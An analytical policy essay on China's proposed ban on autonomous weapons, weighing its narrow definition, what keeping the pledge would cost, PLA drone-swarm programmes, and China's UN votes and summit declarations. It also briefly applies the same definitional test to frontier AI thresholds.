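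Jamming, however, can cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot, and a drone that can continue without the link is more useful in war. Armies may therefore want weapons that they cannot stop in practice, at least for the last minutes of a flight, and somebody has already built and sold one, the Harpy. But a designer can easily keep such a weapon outside China's definition by fitting a stop command that works whenever the radio does. Since China requires that there be "no way" to terminate the operation, the weapon might be exempt even while the enemy is jamming that command.

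If a weapon must be indiscriminate to qualify, and the ban covers only use, then the ban would forbid attacks that are already illegal. It might still be useful, because a specific rule is easier to teach soldiers than a general principle, and a state accused of breaking it would have less room to argue about the circumstances. A protocol would also give states a text that they could later amend.

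A specific rule makes a larger difference when states disagree about what the general law already covers. Before 1995, they disagreed about whether the general ban on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering covered deliberate blinding, and the protocol on blinding lasers settled the dispute. By contrast, no government now argues that it may lawfully use a weapon that kills regardless of target. Kania also saw a risk that a symbolic ban on such weapons could implicitly legitimise developing all the others, including fully autonomous weapons that lack one of the listed traits.

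### China's reasons and the critics' answers

China argues that states must define the weapons before they can control them. In 2022 it called the definition "the key of negotiating any practical control measures" and warned that a broader discussion of dual-use technology would increase disagreement and make any result harder to reach. Chinese delegates have told researchers that they do not consider the definition narrow, because they expect that technically advanced countries, especially the United States, will soon be able to build weapons that operate without any human oversight. On this view, the definition describes a future danger, so the lack of current examples does not count against it.

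Some delegations rejected this order of work in 2018. The chair's summary records one view that the group could move forward without an agreed definition, and another that "policy should drive definitions", meaning that a state should first decide which practice it wants to stop and then define it. The dispute has become harder to sustain since September 2026, when the expert group adopted a description of autonomous weapons by consensus. But the chair called it a "working characterization", so a government that wants more time can still say that no final definition exists.

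China's second concern is that a general prohibition could weaken legitimate defence and even the right to use autonomous technology peacefully. Its paper divides an attack into observation, orientation, decision and action, and a machine may perform some of these steps without causing indiscriminate harm. China gave the example of a reconnaissance drone, which may fly itself but takes no part in killing.

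That is a good argument against banning autonomy in general, but it does little to justify the five characteristics, because a definition can exclude civilian technology by specifying a weapon and what it does. The December 2025 draft of the CCW Group of Governmental Experts does this by covering only systems that can engage a target, which excludes both self-driving lorries and China's reconnaissance drone.

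The argument most favourable to China concerns the weapons it would regulate. Under China's standard, an acceptable weapon must always be under human control, and people must be able to suspend it at any time. Taken literally, this is strict. In its December 2025 draft, the group asked only that people be able to deactivate a weapon in a timely manner, or that the weapon have some means of destroying or neutralising itself. A Harpy with a self-destruct device could satisfy the draft but not China's standard. China also wanted countries to train the people who develop and use these weapons, keep some human-machine interaction throughout the weapon's life, and exercise restraint in research.

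Nobody could enforce this, because China wrote in the same paper that countries should choose their own measures "based on their own national situation". Starting from this gap, Mako argues in the Lieber Institute article that the cumulative list lets a state use highly autonomous weapons as long as it can point to some "appropriate" human involvement. He says such weapons could still fail to recognise civilians or weigh the harm to them, especially in crowded places. A commander remains legally responsible, but it is harder to establish who is to blame when the machine made most of the decisions and a person only watched.

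Mako adds that outsiders see almost nothing of the legal reviews China is supposed to conduct of its new weapons, and that other major powers are not very different. He calls China's position comfortable and low-risk, which fits the table above, but he names no Chinese weapon that escapes the definition. An example would strengthen his case, though the secrecy helps explain why he has none.

The 2022 paper's description of acceptable weapons is therefore the part that would restrict armies. If China agreed to put "can be suspended by human beings at any time" into a binding text, it would accept a limit on weapons that armies already own. Its proposed ban on unacceptable weapons would not limit those weapons.

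### Where the ICRC and the expert group draw the line

The fair comparison between China's position and the ICRC's is between the weapons each would prohibit. Comparisons often go wrong by setting China's five characteristics beside the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon. That definition is much wider, but it only identifies the weapons under discussion, and the ICRC doesn't want to ban all of them.

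| Author | What counts as an autonomous weapon | What it would prohibit | How the conditions combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2022 | Left for further discussion; the focus is on platforms that kill autonomously | Weapons with the five characteristics | All must be present, on the better reading |
| CCW Group of Governmental Experts, draft of December 2025 | A system that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks | Use of weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot comply with the law, and use where their effects cannot be anticipated and limited | Any one is enough |
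| ICRC | A system that selects and applies force to targets without human intervention | Unpredictable weapons, and weapons that target people directly | Either is enough |

The expert group's draft treats three of China's characteristics separately. It prohibits inherently indiscriminate weapons. It also calls on states to ensure that people can deactivate a weapon in time and that the weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. A weapon that nobody can stop is therefore a problem under the draft even if it hits only tanks, whereas its accuracy would exempt it from China's definition, which requires a weapon to have all the listed characteristics. The draft also covers weapons used only to injure or to damage objects, while China's definition is limited to lethal weapons.

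Much of what the draft prohibited was already illegal. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC welcomed the July 2026 version as a basis for negotiation but proposed additions so that the text would "not merely restate" existing law. The criticism that China's ban is redundant therefore applies to the draft too. But the group also set duties for weapons outside the prohibited class that China left to each government.

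The ICRC wanted to prohibit developing or using any autonomous weapon that is triggered by a person's presence or has a target profile representing people. Its moral and practical reasons included the risks that such a weapon might fire on wounded or surrendering soldiers and that police forces or armed groups might later acquire it. The ICRC also wanted to restrict other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus, by contrast, becomes a lawful target while it carries troops, but it may no longer be one by the time an autonomous weapon strikes it.

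A small drone that recognises soldiers by their uniforms and kills them, but that its operator can recall, would be useful to any army fighting in trenches. The ICRC's proposal would prohibit it outright, but China's ban would not cover it, because the operator can stop it and it does not kill regardless of target. The July 2026 draft had no rule specifically against such weapons, which was one of the ICRC's main complaints. The ICRC might accept a Harpy, however, if it attacked only military radars, which are on the ICRC's list of objects that are military by nature, and if its users could predict its effects.

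Single words in these definitions can matter as much as whole lists. In 2025 the expert group's text covered weapons that "select and engage" a target, and delegates disputed whether to add "identify", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. Each added verb is another condition a weapon must meet to be covered. A state could argue that its soldiers had already identified the target by loading a profile of it, so the weapon had not identified anything. When the chair restored "identify" for the 2026 session, he added the sentence on preset target parameters to address the concern that the verb would narrow the scope, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*.

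In September 2026 the chair explained for the record how to read the definition the group was about to adopt. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the words "is capable of" govern the whole definition, and a system's intended purpose and main function don't matter. The group had not adopted delegations' proposals for definitions based on purpose or function. A drone with both a piloted and an autonomous mode would therefore fall within the definition because of what it can do. China's criterion, "absence of human intervention and control during the entire process", instead depends on how a mission is carried out, so the same drone could meet it on one flight and not on the next.

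The chair also explained that a "specific group of targets" means a group that the people planning the attack have picked out themselves, such as a particular enemy formation. A weapon that chooses among a whole class of objects, such as all radars of a certain type, stays inside the definition. The distinction appears to exempt some weapons sent against a formation that officers have already chosen. The exemption may be large, since officers could describe many attacks this way.

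The adopted text kept this definition but dropped the references to predictability and reliability, as Human Rights Watch reported. Those references had helped to explain the ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate. A broad definition doesn't guarantee strong rules, so a reader has to check each separately.

### The test for any definition, including one for frontier AI

A definition passes the test if we can name something it covers that somebody wants to build. If a weapon must have all five characteristics on China's list to count, the list fails, because no army is known to want a weapon that it cannot stop and that kills regardless of target. If any one characteristic is enough, the list passes, because it covers the Harpy. The definition in the blinding-laser protocol also passes, because it covered Norinco's ZM-87.

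A pledge that fails the test may still be useful and honest, but it is not evidence of willingness to give something up. The test should also check whether a definition is too broad. If it covers weapons that hardly anyone would agree to forbid, such as ordinary artillery shells, which also cannot be stopped after firing, governments will ignore it or refuse to sign.

For frontier AI, a definition built on loss of control would probably fail in the same way as China's list. Suppose a government promised never to allow an AI system that humans cannot shut down, that harms people indiscriminately, and that improves itself beyond its makers' expectations. Every developer could say that its model has an off switch and that its engineers planned the improvements, so the promise would not stop any training runs. Outsiders would find it as hard to check the off switch as to check the stop command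 on a drone.

A definition based on computing power is easier to apply because a company can calculate the figure before training begins. If it runs 50,000 chips for sixty days (about 5.2 million seconds) and each chip completes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run takes roughly 10²⁶ operations. The European Union's AI Act uses this kind of measure, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Companies have trained models above that line and plan more, so the definition passes the test.

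The weakness of a computing threshold is that it measures the abilities people fear only indirectly. Better training methods can produce the same abilities with fewer operations, and a company might split one large run into several smaller ones or train a small model on the output of a large one. A fixed number will go out of date, so the text has to give someone the power to revise it and include a rule for adding up related runs.

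A capability threshold addresses the danger directly. It would apply to any model that can do a specified thing in a specified test, such as breaking into a well-defended computer network without human help. The Geneva chair's reading of "is capable of" would work well here, because a developer could not avoid the limit by saying it had intended the model for customer service. But developers learn what a model can do only after training at least part of it, and a careless or dishonest test will understate its abilities. The definition would have to specify who runs the test and how hard they must try to bring out those abilities.

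If exceeding either threshold brings a model within the limit, each threshold can catch models that the other misses. If a model had to exceed both, a developer could avoid the limit by staying just below one, as the maker of an autonomous weapon can avoid China's list by adding a stop command. An official assessing a pledge on frontier AI can check whether its conditions are joined by "and" or "or", then ask the government that made it to name one existing or planned model that the pledge would cover.

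## Estimate what keeping the pledge would cost

The ban that China proposed in April 2018 covers only the use of autonomous weapons and, on the better reading of its definition, only those that nobody can stop and that kill regardless of target. China might give up almost nothing by keeping to such a ban. How much China would give up largely determines how much we can learn from the pledge about its intentions.

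### Cheap and costly pledges

A pledge is costly if a state that doesn't intend to restrain itself would hesitate to make it, because that state would have to give up something it wants or face serious consequences for breaking the pledge. A pledge is cheap if such a state could make it as easily as a state that means it.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that a state intends restraint. A state that does would make the pledge 90% of the time, and a state that doesn't would make it 70% of the time. Out of 100 such states, 30 intend restraint and 27 of them make the pledge. Of the other 70, 49 make it too. So 27 of the 76 pledges, or about 36%, come from states that intend restraint, and the pledge raises the analyst's estimate from 30% to 36%.

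Now suppose keeping the pledge would require a sacrifice, so that only 7 of the 70 states with no intention of restraint (10%) would make it. Of the 34 pledges, 27 come from states that mean them, and the estimate rises to about 79%.

This is Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability when new evidence arrives. The inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for China. The table shows how the answer varies, assuming throughout that states that intend restraint pledge 90% of the time.

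| Chance of restraint before the pledge | If 90% of unrestrained states would pledge | If 70% would | If 40% would | If 10% would |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 13% | 20% | 50% |
| 30% | 30% | 36% | 49% | 79% |
| 60% | 60% | 66% | 77% | 93% |

If states that want restraint and states that don't are equally likely to make a pledge, the pledge is not evidence of which kind of state made it. Two analysts who disagree about China beforehand will still disagree after such a pledge, and both can be reasoning correctly. A pledge that requires little can even be evidence that a state doesn't want restraint. Suppose states that want restraint often hold out for a stronger text and accept this one only half the time, while other states accept it 70% of the time. An analyst who saw a 30% chance that a state wants restraint should then lower that estimate to 23% after it pledges.

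An analyst learns more when a state refuses a pledge that is easy to keep than when it makes one. In the first example, 24 of the 100 states stay silent and only 3 of them intend restraint, so the estimated chance that a silent state intends restraint falls from 30% to about 13%. This inference assumes that restrained states nearly always pledge, but a government that intends restraint may still refuse because it dislikes the treaty's wording or distrusts the other signatories.

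Repeating a pledge adds little evidence, because a state that found it easy to say once will find it easy to say ten times. An analyst who counted ten repeats of the same easy pledge as ten separate pieces of evidence would wrongly end up at 84%. A repeat is stronger evidence if the state would now have to give up more to keep the pledge.

The analyst also has to define "restraint." If it means never using a weapon that kills indiscriminately and cannot be stopped, China probably intended that before making the pledge, as did every other government with a professional army. If it means holding back from drones that choose their own targets, the pledge hardly applies. China could therefore be entirely sincere in Geneva and still tell its rivals almost nothing about the weapons they fear.

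An analyst can't observe how many unrestrained states would make a pledge, so they have to estimate it from what a state would give up by keeping the pledge. To do this, the analyst looks at what the state is doing or plans to do, and judges which of those activities the pledge would stop, how much the state values them, and how likely others are to catch a breach. For instance, a pledge to cap frontier training would affect something Chinese companies do now.

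### The air force's swarm contest

On 13 April 2018, the day China called for the ban, its air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. A month later CETC, a state-owned defence electronics company, announced that dozens of teams had entered the contest, which would take place in June. *中国固定翼无人机集群再创记录 200架协同飞行* (Ma, 2018), a Chinese newspaper report, set out the rules.

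The drones had to fly from take-off to landing with no human intervention and without satellite positioning. In one event they flew in formation through four gates placed at random along the route, and larger, denser and faster formations scored more. In another they had to find and hit real targets among decoys, and lost points for hitting a decoy. In the last event they docked in the air with a lead drone, a step towards recovering and refuelling drones in flight. The air force would give the winning technology priority in its own projects.

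The contest's rule against intervention is very close to the autonomy characteristic in China's Geneva definition. But its scoring rule rewards drones for rejecting decoys, and a drone that rejects decoys does not kill regardless of target, as the definition also requires. A winning swarm would therefore be fully autonomous in the sense China used in Geneva and still fall outside the ban.

The contest doesn't show that the drones could tell a soldier from a civilian, a concern China raised in its April 2018 position paper. Recognizing a decoy tank is easier than recognizing a farmer near a tank. Ma also doesn't mention warheads.

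The contest does show what kind of pledge would have been a sacrifice for China. Ma described autonomous swarms as a field of fierce competition between China and the United States, and noted that the Pentagon's research agency had just announced its own drone-recovery trials. If China had offered to give up swarms that find and hit targets without human intervention, it would have surrendered something its air force was paying attention to that same week.

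Kania concluded from the coincidence that the pledge was unlikely to stop Beijing from building its own autonomous weapons. That conclusion is fair, but the coincidence is weaker evidence of bad faith, because the diplomats and the air force may not have coordinated their announcements, and Kania allowed for "daylight" between the two.

Such contests continued. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) lists two from 2023. One was the fifth edition of a challenge for uncrewed land systems, which included an algorithm competition. The other was a challenge on countering drone swarms.

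### Official ambitions and manufacturers' claims

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), have been open about wanting drone swarms. In 2021 the PLA identified swarms as an area where it could aim to surpass the United States, although it considered itself behind in drones generally, according to *Lessons learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) by the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group. The PLA had been discussing how one command post could coordinate dozens of drones at once since at least 2020.

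In March 2026 the army's newspaper, PLA Daily, ran an article on "winning by quantity" with swarms. The appeal is economic. McCauley explained in *Achieving Victory Through Quantity* that an enemy would have to spend more on developing and producing cheap defences. A force that wants to fight this way has a strong reason to automate, because it will have far more drones than pilots.

These documents are good evidence of what the PLA wants, but evidence of what its drones can do comes mainly from the organisations that build them. According to Asia Society's *PLA Watch 14* (2026), state television reported on 20 January 2026 that a single soldier could control a swarm in a test by the National University of Defense Technology. CETC claims that one person can control 96 drones. *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (Hosford, 2026) describes another state television broadcast, in which engineers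 said the drones could finish a mission together with "zero signal" and "without human controls".

Those claims describe two ways of operating. In one, a person supervises many drones and could presumably call them back. In the other, the drones have lost contact and continue on their own. Only the second comes close to China's definition, and it is harder for a television audience to check.

Similar claims from civilian companies may make CETC's more credible, as Hosford thought, but companies that want the same military contracts have the same reason to exaggerate. One small firm, Xuzhou Shuotai, sells a camera module with "autonomous target recognition" that fits a quadcopter with ten-inch propellers. A product listing doesn't show that the feature works in smoke or against camouflage.

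CETC has also criticized hype in the industry. Liang (2026) reported in *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* that the company's research institute argued in September 2026 that an impressive display of hundreds of drones does not prove fighting ability, and listed five abilities that a swarm needs. The institute said that Chinese swarms could already screen targets on their own, see through camouflage and carry out a mission from reconnaissance to strike and damage assessment. It admitted weaknesses in spotting small targets against cluttered backgrounds and in combining air, land and sea drones. These admissions make the institute's claims more believable, but the claims still come from the manufacturer.

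One of the five abilities is "autonomous learning and evolution". China's Geneva definition lists evolution as a characteristic of the weapons it would ban, so CETC, a state company, is openly pursuing an ability that resembles a characteristic of those weapons. According to the institute, swarms have moved from fixed programming to learning from trial and error and simulated opponents, and the next goal is "fully autonomous online evolution", which presumably means learning without human help while in operation. This weakens the argument that nobody wants the weapons China described, at least for this characteristic. But CETC could keep its swarms outside the definition by saying that it had foreseen whatever they learned.

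### What procurement records add

Tenders and contracts are better evidence than television because they lead to spending. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 requests for AI-related goods and services that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The requests covered every domain of war. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles, and others were for software to help missiles tell targets from background clutter and to improve torpedo homing.

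American doctrine divides targeting into finding a target, fixing its location, tracking it, choosing the weapon and the moment, engaging, and assessing the damage. Most of the Chinese targeting requests concerned the first three steps, and a few concerned damage assessment. A weapon is autonomous when software does the choosing and engaging, and the authors did not report a concentration of requests for those two steps. A commander who uses software to find a ship and then decides to fire has not used an autonomous weapon, so even a broad ban on such weapons would not cover these requests.

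The study by Probasco and colleagues doesn't show that the PLA has no interest in automating the decision to fire. The researchers had no access to classified documents, left most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles to a later study, and found no requests for major weapons, and those are the places where one would look for such interest. The requests they did study were often small, with deadlines of three to six months, which suggests experiments, and they don't show whether anything worked or entered service. Other researchers cannot easily check the requests, because they are no longer online and the researchers withheld the individual references.

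CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* is better evidence of spending. It counted 2,857 AI-related contract notices from the same two years, with 1,560 organisations winning at least one contract. State-owned companies and research institutes with long ties to the military still led, but the number of winners suggests that the programme is too broad for Beijing to end quietly with a single decision.

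Accounts that go further tend to rest on inference. CSET's *Machines in the Alleyways*, a notice of an article in The Diplomat, mentions PLA-linked research on lethal swarms for urban fighting with minimal human oversight. Such research shows what some officers and engineers are thinking about, but not whether a commander has approved it. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* reports that the PLA is testing AI for uncrewed combat vehicles. That is closer to a weapon, but a test doesn't show who gives the order to fire.

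### Which programmes the pledge would stop

In 2019 Zhuhai Ziyan, a company in Guangdong, told the state-run newspaper Global Times that up to ten of its helicopter drones, armed with mortar shells, grenade launchers or machine guns, could take off and fly to a designated target by themselves. Once ordered to attack, they would engage it together without further help. Under China's definition, that order probably counts as human intervention during the task, which is enough to exempt the drones.

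| Programme | What the evidence documents | What remains inference | Would the pledge stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air force swarm contest, 2018 | Rules requiring full autonomy and hits on real targets | Whether the air force adopted the technology, and in what weapon | No, it was a test |
| Ziyan armed helicopter drones, 2019 | The maker's statement that they attack autonomously after an order | How they choose among targets nearby | No, a person orders the attack |
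| Swarm test by the defence university, 2026 | A state television report that one soldier can control the swarm | Whether the soldier approves each target | No, it was a test, with a person in control |
| CETC swarm without a signal, 2026 | The engineers' claim that it completes missions alone | Whether it is armed and works under jamming | Not on the better reading; otherwise yes, if armed |
| Learning during a mission | A stated goal that CETC says is still ahead | Whether the army wants it in armed drones | Not on the better reading; otherwise yes, if armed |
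| Software for finding and tracking targets, 2023–24 | Published requests for it | Whether the PLA adopted any | No, it is not a weapon |

On the better reading, the pledge covers only weapons with all five characteristics, so it stops none of these programmes. If lethality and one other characteristic are enough, it would forbid using an armed swarm that has lost contact with its operators, or one that keeps learning in combat, but the PLA could still build both and keep them ready.

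China would have to give up more if the pledge used its own 2022 description of acceptable weapons, which people must be able to suspend "at any time". A swarm that completes its mission with no signal doesn't meet that condition, because nobody can reach it to suspend it. If China accepted the condition in a binding text, it would have to stop using, at least for attacks, the feature that its engineers advertised on television. A foreign official could ask Beijing for this pledge using words that China has already published.

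China gave up little by making the 2018 pledge, but it may have taken some risk. Five military powers, including the United States and Russia, rejected any new law in 2018, although they too could have kept to a ban this narrow. They may have feared that negotiators would widen it once talks began. China ran the same risk, though the consensus rule would let it block a wider text. This risk is a reason to estimate that nearer 70% than 95% of unrestrained states would make such a pledge. At that share, China's statement should have raised an analyst's confidence in Chinese restraint by only a few percentage points.

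Keeping the pledge also means giving up more as the technology improves. In 2018 Kania thought AI was too immature and brittle for an army to gain anything from fully autonomous weapons, so a government that renounced them then was giving up a distant possibility. If CETC's claims are even half true, China would now give up a real military capability by renouncing swarms that fight without a signal. A clear restatement of the pledge that covered such swarms would therefore be new evidence of its sincerity.

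### Why a state would make a low-cost pledge

Analysts have suggested several motives, which can operate together but predict different behaviour.

China may want to slow its rivals. Kania wondered whether the aim was to pressure the United States and other democracies, where the public is more sensitive to killer robots. Chinese military writing on "legal warfare" describes using law to restrict an opponent and weaken its legitimacy. Kania also pointed out that Beijing complained about American "hegemonism" in cyber conflict but did not restrain its own offensive forces.

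The problem with this explanation is that the text wouldn't slow anybody. China's definition excludes swarms with an off switch, whether American or Chinese, and development stays legal for both countries. The pledge could hurt the United States only by embarrassing it, through headlines saying that China supports a ban and Washington does not. If embarrassing Washington is the main motive, we would expect China to publicise American refusals, resist inspections, and lose interest if Washington offers to sign the same text. Washington could easily test this by offering to sign it with inspections added.

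A second possible motive is reputation among non-aligned states, many of which want a treaty. If this is the motive, China should speak most warmly about the pledge at the UN and say little about it in military publications at home, where no foreign audience would reward it. When campaigners asked about the pledge in April 2018, the delegation confirmed the same day that it covered only the use of autonomous weapons. This is some evidence that reputation was not the whole motive, because a vague answer could have won China more approval.

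The same answer fits a desire to keep options open, which is how Kania explained the changes of wording between China's papers. That desire would also explain why China's definition leaves so much out. It doesn't explain why China spoke up, since silence would have kept even more options open, so one of the other motives would also have to be involved. To test this explanation, a diplomat could offer China a text as narrow as its own proposal, with a fixed date for starting negotiations. China would accept if it wanted the rule and find a reason to wait if it wanted to keep its options open.

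Finally, Chinese leaders may really worry about escalation or about losing command of their own weapons. The PLA is the armed wing of the Communist Party, and its duties include keeping the party in power. Such worries would fit the distrust of subordinates that Kania described. In a 2025 study, two PLA officers also insisted on keeping party control over uncrewed warfare, which they expected to become "a primary mode of modern combat," according to Gertz in *China shifting military forces to advanced drone warfare*.

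Distrust of officers can also lead to more automation. Probasco and colleagues found that the PLA values AI decision aids partly because it thinks they compensate for weaknesses in its officer corps. Leaders who doubt their officers may prefer software they have approved in advance. Writers in PLA Daily have complained that drone warfare moves too fast for China's chain of command, citing the Ukrainian battlefield system Delta as an example. American analysts doubt that the party will let officers decide for themselves, according to DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026). If war requires faster decisions and the party won't let officers make them, leaving them to machines becomes more attractive.

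Evidence of real concern would therefore have to come from inside the PLA, where such steps would gain China nothing from foreigners. It might be an order requiring a working recall command on every armed drone, exercises in which units practise stopping a swarm, or a programme the PLA cancelled because it could not guarantee control. Such steps would continue even if the Geneva talks collapsed, whereas a pledge made to improve China's reputation or embarrass Washington would lose its purpose.

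Of these explanations, keeping options open fits the wording best, and slowing rivals fits it worst. Concern about command appears in Chinese military writing but doesn't reliably lead to restraint. A state with that concern would also find the pledge easy to keep, since it would be promising not to do something it already feared. So the fact that a pledge is easy to keep doesn't by itself show that China was insincere.

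### What a cheap pledge can still do

The calculation with 100 states assumes that intentions are fixed and estimates only what a pledge reveals about them. A pledge can also change what a state does later, because other governments can quote it. A state that breaks its own declared standard can be accused of hypocrisy as well as criticized for the act itself. If China one day deployed a weapon that nobody could stop, its critics could quote China's own definition, which Beijing would find harder to dismiss than a standard that Washington wrote.

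A pledge also helps officials who already favoured caution. Suppose an arms company proposes an armed swarm with no recall command. A Chinese diplomat or military lawyer who objects can say that the country has told the UN such weapons are unacceptable, so the company has to argue against national policy as well as one official. Such objections might usually fail, but if they succeeded in only one in twenty of the states that pledged without meaning it, the 36% in the first example would become about 39%. That gain is modest, but it is about half as large as the increase from learning that the state had pledged.

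A pledge has this effect only on weapons its wording covers. The official could use the 2018 definition to oppose a swarm that has no recall command, attacks at random and learns in unforeseen ways, but hardly any company would propose one. The 2022 phrase about suspending a weapon "at any time" would be far more useful, because it applies to drones that companies are trying to sell. But a company can reply that China also let each country choose its own measures.

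A pledge that requires China to give up little can do harm if other governments think it requires a lot and relax their own precautions. They can avoid this by giving the pledge a few points of weight and asking China to include the 2022 phrase in its next proposal.

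## Check the pledge against votes and negotiating conduct

China gave up little by proposing its ban in April 2018, so the proposal is weak evidence of which limits it would accept. Its later choices are better evidence. Since 2018 China has voted on autonomous weapons in the UN General Assembly, decided whether to join declarations at three summits on military AI, and taken part in the Geneva negotiation that produced an agreed text in September 2026.

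A state's choice is most informative when it could easily have chosen differently and could not rely on another state to object for it. In Geneva, where decisions require consensus, a delegation can stay quiet while another state blocks a text. In the General Assembly in New York, a majority decides, so no other state can block a text on China's behalf, and the UN publishes how each state voted. But Assembly resolutions on disarmament are only recommendations, so a government can vote for talks on a treaty it doesn't want without being obliged to sign anything. An analyst therefore needs the record from both cities.

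### China's votes in the General Assembly

States normally vote on a disarmament resolution twice, first in October or November in the First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament committee, where every member has a seat, and then in the full Assembly, usually in December. The Assembly counts only votes for and against in calculating a majority. With more than 150 states in favour each time, an abstention by China couldn't change the result and only showed where China stood.

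| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | What the record shows about China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Abstained on the whole text and on a paragraph about human rights |
| First Committee, 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Gave an explanation of vote; the totals don't reveal the vote itself |
| General Assembly, 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | The totals don't reveal its vote; a library entry lists it as a sponsor, probably by mistake |
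| First Committee, 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Abstained |

The 2023 resolution was mild. According to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, the sponsors wanted the Assembly to express concern about an arms race and ask the Secretary-General to report on governments' views. They did not ask for a treaty. The United States voted in favour. China abstained, along with Iran, Israel, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

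The October 2026 resolution went much further and called for negotiations on rules, according to the AFP report in The Straits Times. The United States, which had voted for the 2023 text, voted against this one, and Israel and North Korea went from abstaining to voting against. China abstained both times. This suggests that it neither strongly opposed negotiations nor wanted them, since it could easily have voted no alongside the United States and Russia or joined the 163 states that voted yes.

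Readers can look for China's reasons in its explanation of vote, a short speech a delegation gives about why it voted as it did. In 2023 Iran gave three reasons for abstaining: the sponsors had not defined autonomous weapons clearly, they had brought in human rights unnecessarily, and they had referred to a conference that excluded some states. China probably shared at least the second objection, since it abstained on the paragraph that mentioned a Human Rights Council resolution. It has also insisted for years on settling the definition first. But these are inferences from what China has done elsewhere, and Iran's speech is not a substitute for a Chinese one.

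The other obvious explanation for China's abstention is concern about the forum. China calls the CCW the most appropriate place for the subject, and Russia argued in 2023 that the resolution would fragment the discussion. But that concern did not require an abstention. The sponsors had written that states should address the problem "in particular through" the CCW's expert group, and China could have done as the United States did, voting for the text and putting its objection to any parallel process on record.

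Votes on single paragraphs can help separate these explanations. The First Committee held eleven such votes in 2023 and another eleven in 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025). If the roll calls show that China supported every paragraph on the weapons themselves and abstained only on those about human rights or other forums, it objected to the surrounding provisions rather than the substance. Abstaining on the paragraphs about a future instrument would mean that it objected to the substance. Reaching Critical Will also lists China among the delegations that explained their votes in 2025, and its explanation is the best available source for Beijing's reasons.

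The UN library's entry for resolution 80/57, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), could also mislead readers because it lists China among twelve additional sponsors. If that were right, China would have sponsored a resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2025 and refused to support one ten months later, a sharp reversal that would need explaining.

The entry listing China as a sponsor is probably wrong. The same list includes Russia, which had asked for separate votes on the text and rejects any new law on these weapons. The entry takes the sponsors from the record of the Assembly's 51st meeting, but the Assembly voted at its 52nd. China also explained its vote in the committee, which UN rules don't let a state do on its own proposal, although it could in theory have become a sponsor afterwards. A cataloguer may have attached the sponsors of some other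 resolution. The roll call in the record of the 52nd meeting would settle the question, because a sponsor is very unlikely to have abstained. The Assembly also voted on autonomous weapons in 2024, so the claim that China "has always abstained" needs checking against that roll call too.

### The papers of 2021 and 2025

China has supported limits on military AI more strongly in its written statements than in its votes. In December 2021, at the CCW's previous Review Conference, China's disarmament ambassador, Li Song, presented a position paper on regulating military uses of AI. The South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, quoted him as saying that countries, "especially great powers, should exercise restraint in developing AI weapon systems". He also said that China opposed using AI to seek absolute military superiority.

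This went beyond the 2018 statement by addressing development. But Li proposed no way to test whether a country was showing restraint, and no government admits to seeking absolute superiority. By referring to great powers, Beijing could also direct the advice at Washington without excluding itself.

According to HotNews' Romanian report *ONU a ratat șansa unui tratat privind ”roboții ucigași*, people who followed the talks at that conference named Russia, India and the United States, but not China, among the states that doubted the need for a treaty. That is consistent with Chinese support for a treaty, but also with Chinese silence, since other states had already raised three larger objections.

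Four years later, China gave two accounts of its position within a month. On 29 October 2025, its Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the speech in which the delegation supported a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature". A working paper that China submitted to the CCW parties, dated 27 November, supports further work by the expert group "in accordance with its mandate" and describes what the CCW can offer as "possible recommendations on options". It does not mention a binding instrument or a ban.

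The same thing had happened in April 2018, when China called for a protocol in a speech but left it out of a paper that same week. The pattern suggests that Beijing is more willing to voice support for a treaty than to put that support in a document other delegations can cite. But the 2025 omission may have a more ordinary explanation. The working paper covers the whole convention, with long passages on mine clearance, and China submitted it after the annual meeting had ended. According to Reaching Critical Will, that meeting lasted 31 minutes and skipped its general debate, so the paper probably replaced the general speech that China had no chance to make.

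### Declarations at the military-AI summits

The summits on "responsible" military AI each ended with a legally non-binding declaration that governments could choose whether to join. The Netherlands hosted the first in February 2023, South Korea the second in September 2024 and Spain the third in February 2026.

China joined the short "call to action" at the first summit, in The Hague. It did not join the longer "blueprint for action" in Seoul, although the United States did. At the third summit, in A Coruña, 35 of the 85 participating countries signed the declaration, but China and the United States declined, according to the Geopolitechs newsletter article *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, which reproduces the Chinese readout.

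Refusing a pledge that is easy to keep is usually more informative than making one. Beijing's refusal in Seoul is stronger evidence than its refusal in A Coruña, where neither Beijing nor Washington could embarrass the other. In Seoul, Beijing let Washington appear more responsible, which a government concerned mainly with its image would have tried to avoid.

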